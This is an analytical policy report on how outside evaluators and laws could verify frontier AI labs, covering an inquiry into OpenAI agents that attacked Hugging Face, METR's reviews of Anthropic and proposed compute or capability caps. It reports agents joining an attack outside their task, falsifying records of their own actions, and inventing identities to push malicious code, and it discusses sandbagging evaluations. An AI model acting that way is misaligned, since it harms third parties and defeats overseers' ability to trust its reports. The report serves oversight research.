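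More than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack, although their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task. They also recognised that they were in a test. So a model that recognises a test may still misbehave in it, particularly when cheating looks like the way to pass.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to look at more data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, so they could not query it. They also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

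On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

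The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their AI analysts had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

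The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was an obvious small experiment, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

The main findings seem solid despite these problems. The messages and transcripts largely corroborate each other on how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. Individual anecdotes are less certain, because the investigators could not check all of them by hand.

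OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, or how training had produced the behaviour. In July, METR had called for independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, and it accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. In six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues produced a good account of what the agents did, but nobody outside the company has established whether it was negligent.

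### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

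In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Unlike in the spring, METR also had its own assessment. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, information about training, and interviews with the people who build the models. Scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the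 overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

This result depended on inside access, because Anthropic had three unreleased models better than anything on sale. As thezvi points out, including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

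The evidence about what caused the speed-up is harder to judge. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's doubts about the February survey also apply to it. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out so much evidence that readers largely have to trust METR on this point.

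### Would a review catch a dishonest company?

METR found the miscounted survey answer and the over-confident "not yet" because Anthropic had given it material that contradicted Anthropic's own text. Neither finding proves bad faith, and a company that wanted to deceive METR would have withheld that material. After its first review, in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had often assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

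Some reviewers have had even less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of its August report. The reviewers could criticise the reasoning, but they could not have found an incident that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic also commissions these reviews itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) observes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

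The Hugging Face investigators came closest to testing whether a company had given them everything. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind one message in ten, about ten of the 100 searches would have failed.

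But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a dishonest company could have removed the same episode from both. Detecting that requires a record the company cannot edit. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack, which supported 13 July as the date the agents lost access. If a training run stays inside company A's own data centre, there is no outside victim with separate logs to compare.

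Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They were investigating the conduct of OpenAI's agents, and the pressure would probably have been greater if they had been investigating OpenAI itself.

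## Turning voluntary access into a legal duty

An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has to consider whether the company will invite them back, as the Hugging Face investigators admitted they did. A company *grants* access if it may refuse or withdraw that access without breaking any rule, and *owes* access if someone else, usually a regulator or a court, can compel it to let the evaluator in. A contract falls between the two. For example, METR could object if Anthropic broke their agreement, but Anthropic chose to sign it and does not have to renew it.

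A company that is free to refuse evaluators can do so selectively. Suppose it expects trouble from one of its five models and invites evaluators to test only the other four. Every report is then honest and favourable, but nobody outside the company has seen the model it was worried about. A legal duty to admit evaluators prevents this, but it achieves little if a bad report has no consequences. The law therefore also has to settle who receives the findings and what those recipients can order the company to do.

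### Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested several of Anthropic's models before release. In 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its safeguards. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and described concern inside the British government. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relays the report, gives no explanation from Anthropic.

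Only selected US organisations can use Mythos 5.1, because it will do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that the general version, Claude Fable 5.1, blocks. This restriction alone doesn't explain the refusal, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and AISI still tested it. But those tests had gone badly, with AISI recording 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noted that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment.

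The company might have refused access because it feared another escape or because it disliked the last report. Outsiders cannot tell which, and AISI has no statutory power to demand the model or an explanation. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. AISI may still get the model later, but its findings can no longer change the safeguards before launch.

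### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure they don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

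*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) adds that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Anthropic could satisfy the Accord by using METR or Accenture and still refuse access to AISI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The Federal Trade Commission might treat it as deception if a company falsely told customers that it was following the Accord, but a company can reduce that risk by promising very little.

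An executive order in June had also set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Accord itself states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What the states and the EU require

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law makes companies admit an outside auditor. Only Illinois's SB 315 has that requirement among the three state frontier laws that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares.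 Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that SB 315's yearly audits will begin in 2028 and will check whether companies comply with the law's safeguards.

The European Union already has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a *systemic risk*, and requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give the testers access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers,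 including those that refuse access.

These powers apply to models on the European market. Anthropic could argue that they don't cover Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations can use. The Commission might reply that Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model. The Act's preamble also largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, so A could probably reserve a model for its research staff without having to give the Commission access to it.

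### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would explicitly cover internal use. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total, so a company could not stay under the threshold by shifting computing power from one stage of training to another.

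The bill provides for two checks. A *large* developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework. A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether the framework is good enough, since a company could otherwise pass by following a weak one.

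The verifier could ask for access to any staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed for its work. The company could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. A list of approved interviewees like OpenAI's would be hard to defend under these terms. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The public would get a redacted copy with reasons for the redactions, and the official could review any that seemed too broad.

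After an adverse report, the company would have 14 days to say how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would then judge whether the response was adequate. But the penalties in this part of the bill cover conduct such as refusing access, missing deadlines or misleading the government. The bill does not itself require a company to carry out the recommendations, although it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. A company might therefore meet the deadline while proposing to do very little.

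The government could do much more if the danger were imminent. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

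| | White House Accord | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies |
| **Who checks** | Evaluator chosen by the company | State office | European Commission or its experts | Auditor and licensed verifier, both hired by the company |
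| **Access** | Whatever the company agrees | Published framework and incident reports | Documents, model and, if needed, source code | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary |
| **Findings go to** | Board committee | State office | European Commission | Commerce Department and company; redacted copy to the public |
| **Penalty** | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
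| **Status, December 2026** | Signed, voluntary | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force | In committee |

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company could refuse its verifier access for about four years before the daily fines added up to that much. If A expected to lose $400 million in sales by delaying a model for a month, it would lose less by refusing access for that month and paying $30 million in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably deter A more than the fine.

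Congress looks unlikely to pass the bill in this form. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse on 3 January, when the new Congress meets with Democratic majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December the states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

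The main dispute is over *preemption*, by which a federal law overrides state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits, and might end Illinois's audits before the first one begins. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Her version would also let federal officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards, a power now missing after an ordinary adverse report.

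Legal definitions can leave gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before the bill was introduced, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The attack would probably count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, which has no such exclusion for loss-of-control incidents.

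### Amodei's proposal and the companies already ahead

In June 2026, three months before his essay on pacing, Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws while the risks were uncertain, because detailed rules might have missed the dangers that turned out to matter. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities, ended that uncertainty. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers.

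Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

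This would be easier to trigger than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, because the risk would not have to be imminent. But Amodei describes a power over deployment, whereas the bill would also let the government stop development and internal use. A power over releases alone would do little to stop A from using a model to build its successor.

Critics suspect that companies asking for regulation want to keep competitors out. Testing and legal work cost a newcomer nearly as much as a leader, and the leaders help write the rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law. In August, smaller AI companies complained that they couldn't see the federal government's framework for frontier models, which officials had discussed with the largest developers at the White House (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

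Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it leaves newcomers alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The thresholds largely support his claim. If the checks cost $20 million a year, they would add 0.6 per cent to the AI development spending of a company that had only just become very large, which would be about $3.3 billion a year. They would add 6 per cent for a company that had only just become large, although it would face only the simpler audit.

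The thresholds protect small companies but leave some gaps in verification. A laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold nothing would not count as large, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better training methods made dangerous models cheaper to build. I am more worried about these gaps than about the burden on start-ups.

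### Private verifiers with a public licence

Both Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act allow private organisations to do the checking under government supervision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this arrangement because lawmakers can avoid writing detailed technical standards into a law that would soon be out of date. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy suggests this is a real danger. Amodei writes that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, minor ones may take up 95 per cent of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Private verifiers can also pay more than the government does for scarce expertise.

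States have tried weaker versions. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. The private body would set the terms of access and report to the state, and a developer that failed would lose its certificate and the protection in lawsuits that came with it. SB 813 does not appear among the state frontier laws that Broadband Breakfast described in late November. Under AB 1405, the measure behind California's registry of AI auditors, auditors enrol with the state, which also takes reports of misconduct, but no developer has to hire an auditor or open its records. Virginia has a law on independent verifiers, but it imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper.

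Verifiers could win customers by being lenient, and credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. The US government registers them, but the banks that sell securities choose and pay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006.

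AI verifiers would have even fewer customers. If six developers needed a verifier, one that lost a contract would lose a sixth of the market. Suppose a lenient report keeps a contract worth $10 million, and exposure would lose the verifier a licence worth $40 million. By the deterrence condition, the verifier is better off financially being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. That chance might be much lower if only a catastrophe would expose a lenient report.

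The FRONTIER Act contains some good protections. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if a model it had passed proved unsafe, unless it had found the fault and the company had ignored its advice. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to check the findings, much as engineers rechecked the chimneys in Gujarat. But the company would still choose its verifier. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might attract more verifiers but would remove one reason for them to be strict. If the department had licensed only three verifiers, it would also hesitate to revoke one of their licences.

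The standard itself allows leniency. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected AI to cure several diseases could approve almost any safeguards. A second verifier might disagree, but the department would struggle to show that the first had been dishonest. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally would help, and the rules could also limit how much weight a verifier may give to speculative benefits.

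### When rivals agree to slow down

None of these laws caps compute or limits the pace of development. If A and B want a cap of 10²⁷ operations, they have to agree on it themselves, which may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. An agreement to limit training looks similar. Customers who claimed they had paid more or received worse products as a result could sue for triple damages.

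A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might treat AI companies differently because they would be holding back a technology that they think might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that reduced it, but few company lawyers would want to depend on that distinction.

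Agreements on how to test models carry less antitrust risk, since courts generally weigh the benefits of a common safety standard against its effect on competition. Checking a cap is riskier, because rivals who exchange figures on their chips and release plans are sharing the kind of information that helps a cartel. An independent evaluator could collect the figures and tell B only whether A had kept to the cap. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) considers a version in which several developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it finds dangerous capabilities. It also considers a legal requirement to pause, which would raise fewer antitrust problems.

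A law that imposed the cap would be the safest route for the companies, and US antitrust law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for one. Congress could instead exempt agreements that meet certain conditions. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements made under government supervision. The government used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but nobody has tested whether it would cover a slowdown in AI. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. This is quicker to get than a new law, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

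A might also adopt the cap alone. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so if A wrote the cap into its framework as a safeguard against catastrophic risk, its annual auditor would have to check it, and a breach could cost A up to $1 million a day. B could do the same. But A could remove the cap from its framework at any time, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. And if A and B had arranged their matching caps in private, they would again be exposed to liability under the Sherman Act.

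## Whether evaluators inside laboratories could verify a slowdown

Suppose Congress has made such agreements legal, and companies A, B and C have each promised to keep every training run below 10²⁷ operations for a year. Evaluators already have desks in all three offices. They can verify the agreement only if six premises hold:

1. They can see all the relevant work that a company does.
2. They can compare what they see with a precise rule.
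3. They may tell the other parties what they find.
4. They check every party equally.
5. No developer capable of overtaking the parties stays outside the agreement.
6. A finding triggers a response.

### What the evaluators can see

A run large enough to break the cap would take up much of A's chip schedule. Suppose A used only 100,000 of its 300,000 chips, and the run lasted about 290 days. An evaluator who picked ten chip-hours at random during the run and asked what each was for would still have less than a 2 per cent chance of missing it. If the records are honest, a forbidden run is far easier to find than a fault that a model shows once in 10,000 attempts.

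Evaluators would find it harder to police particular research activities, which IFP's thresholds would require. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to human reviewers. METR's six evaluators could read all 50, but Anthropic's software would have chosen those transcripts.

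Evaluators' access also has gaps. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees when it studied Anthropic's pace and did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. The embedded team sees more, but not the models' architecture. Engineers often estimate the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. If Anthropic treats the number of weights as architecture, the evaluators can't use this estimate to check the chip records. At OpenAI, METR is examining only one run, so it can't tell whether another run exceeded a cap.

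### Five things a rule could limit

The leading companies have not agreed on a common limit. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic stated that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For now, evaluators could check only a company's individual promises, such as Anthropic's delay of its next training run until January. A common rule could take several forms:

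| Limit on | What evaluators would measure | How a company could comply on paper | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute per training run** | Operations from the start of a run to its end | Split one run into several, each starting from the last one's weights | Records of each model's ancestry |
| **Total research compute** | Operations spent on experiments, training and research agents | Record research as customer service | Customers' bills |
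| **Capability thresholds** | Scores on agreed tests | Submit a weaker model, or train it to fail | Tests of checkpoints that the evaluators choose |
| **AI's share of research** | Proportion of research tasks that AI leads | Have a person approve each step | Logs of what that person changed |
| **Release dates** | When customers first get a model | Use the model internally | Training records and logs of staff use |

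If C trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations and then starts a "new" run from its weights with the same number, it has used almost twice its allowance on one model. Evaluators can prevent this by adding up the operations from every training run that contributed to a model's weights. But C could still make faster progress under the cap by finding a better training method. If METR is right that compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic could have fully complied with a rule that held the growth of training compute to its earlier rate while its rate of progress roughly doubled. To slow progress, a cap has to be low enough to offset gains in efficiency.

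A limit on total research compute would cover many small experiments that a cap on single runs misses. But suppose A reports that 60 per cent of its 300,000 chips serve customers, while its customer bills account for only 45 per cent. The 45,000 chips unaccounted for could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than half of what the cap allows for a single run.

If a rule favoured safety work, as IFP proposes, evaluators would also have to judge what the research was for. Anthropic classified about 6 per cent of its research compute as safety work in one week in July. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company warned that compute is an imperfect guide to a laboratory's focus on safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. If a rule required 20 per cent, A could meet much of the requirement by relabelling projects, because some work,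 such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, is useful for both safety and sales.

Capability thresholds are the limits most closely tied to the dangers people worry about, but a company subject to one benefits from a low score. Most safeguards for AI tests are meant to prevent inflated scores, such as those a developer gets by training its model on the answers. An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low can briefly retrain the model on similar tasks. If the model becomes skilled after a few hundred examples, it probably had the ability already.

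A limit on the *speed* of progress would be much harder to apply. METR's figure for Anthropic is 1.9, but Lorica points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. If the limit were 1.5, the same assessment could support a finding of either compliance or breach. METR warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). IFP notes that benchmarks run independently by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The parties would have to agree on the tests, models and starting period before anyone knew the results.

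Release dates are easy to check but reveal the least about whether a laboratory has slowed down. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. A ban on releases during those months would not have stopped this training, and outsiders would not have known the training was happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

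### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September to show how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The Index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of the work as AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

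IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

Company B would have good reason to distrust a limit based on this index, because Anthropic chose the records and its own model graded the work. Evaluators could draw a fresh sample and have people grade it. But even an accurate index measures who does the work and not how fast it goes. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

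1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is *Amdahl's law*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. If the Index measured working time, eliminating the time spent on the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the 90 per cent at AL3 or above would make it 1.8 times as fast. A company could therefore keep to a limit on AL4 work by leaving people nominally in charge, and still speed up its research as its models became quicker assistants.

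Staff estimates would not solve this problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that their labour sped up by a factor of 1.55, compared with the reported fourfold gain in productivity. METR treated Anthropic's later informal polls as very weak evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. An auditor could check this share against payroll and invoices, though the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

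OpenAI proposed a different measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text, and use the result in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its internal scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The measure is *log-perplexity*. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its score over N tokens is

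log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of company code that it kept out of their training, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before they pass it.

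An evaluator with the model and the test text could reproduce a perplexity score far more quickly than METR could complete its 11-week assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was much better than compute alone because it also reflects more efficient training.

But the score covers only pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, because most of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between them came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* notes that Pachocki himself accepts that the measure omits gains from written reasoning. A company could also make a model look weak on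 OpenAI's test by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards. Evaluators could expose this by using secret, varied texts and repeating the test after each stage of training. They would still need a separate limit on reinforcement learning.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose B's model scores 0.80 with tokens that average four characters, and C's scores 0.90 with tokens that average five. Per character, B's score is 0.20 and C's is 0.18, so C's model predicts better even though its score per token is worse. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

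### What the other companies learn

Although parts of its November report were redacted, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Under similar terms, an evaluator could probably tell B that A had kept to the cap. B could rely more on that verdict, without seeing the evidence, if the rule is simple. Two competent people who count operations from the same records should get nearly the same number, whereas METR wrote that much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under a speed limit, B would have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty.

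Other laws may also prevent companies from disclosing information. thezvi suggests that US securities rules could explain why Anthropic has not published its own perplexity scores, since the company sold shares to the public and is in a restricted period until 14 December. A confidential report to an evaluator might avoid this problem.

OpenAI's current assessments would give B no verdict, because they don't cover its commitments. Where verdicts do exist, unequal checks are also a problem. Suppose deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection, and evaluators would catch 80 per cent of violations at A but only 30 per cent at B. A would comply but B would have reason to cheat, so A would be foolish to accept this arrangement. Under the White House Accord, companies can choose evaluators with different access and methods.

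### Developers that stay outside

The premise that no capable developer stays outside is stricter than it needs to be. An outsider defeats the agreement only if it can catch up before the agreement ends. If it is g months behind and keeps its old pace, while the members slow to a fraction s of theirs, it catches up after

g / (1 − s) months

Microsoft did not sign the Accord. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol ready for METR to test by June, so on the perplexity measure Microsoft was at least five months behind in late November. Assuming a gap of exactly five months, Microsoft would catch up in five months if the members stopped completely, and in ten if they halved their pace. An agreement among A, B and C could therefore be useful for a few months even without every rival. A year-long halt would also need Microsoft and perhaps several others to join.

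Voluntary membership looks uncertain. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Altman and Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, and that Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Chinese developers would have to either join through an agreement between governments or stay too far behind to matter.

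### One auditor for several companies

If an evaluator finds a breach at one company today, the other companies have no agreed response. After METR's report in November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised that the company would do its own analysis of how it measured up to its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic announced its six-week delay the same month, but nothing obliged any other company to react. Reviews like METR's are also slow. METR started work on 12 August and published its report 85 days later. If B then needed 60 days to restart training, it would be ready on day 145, which is too late if the breakout time is 120 days.

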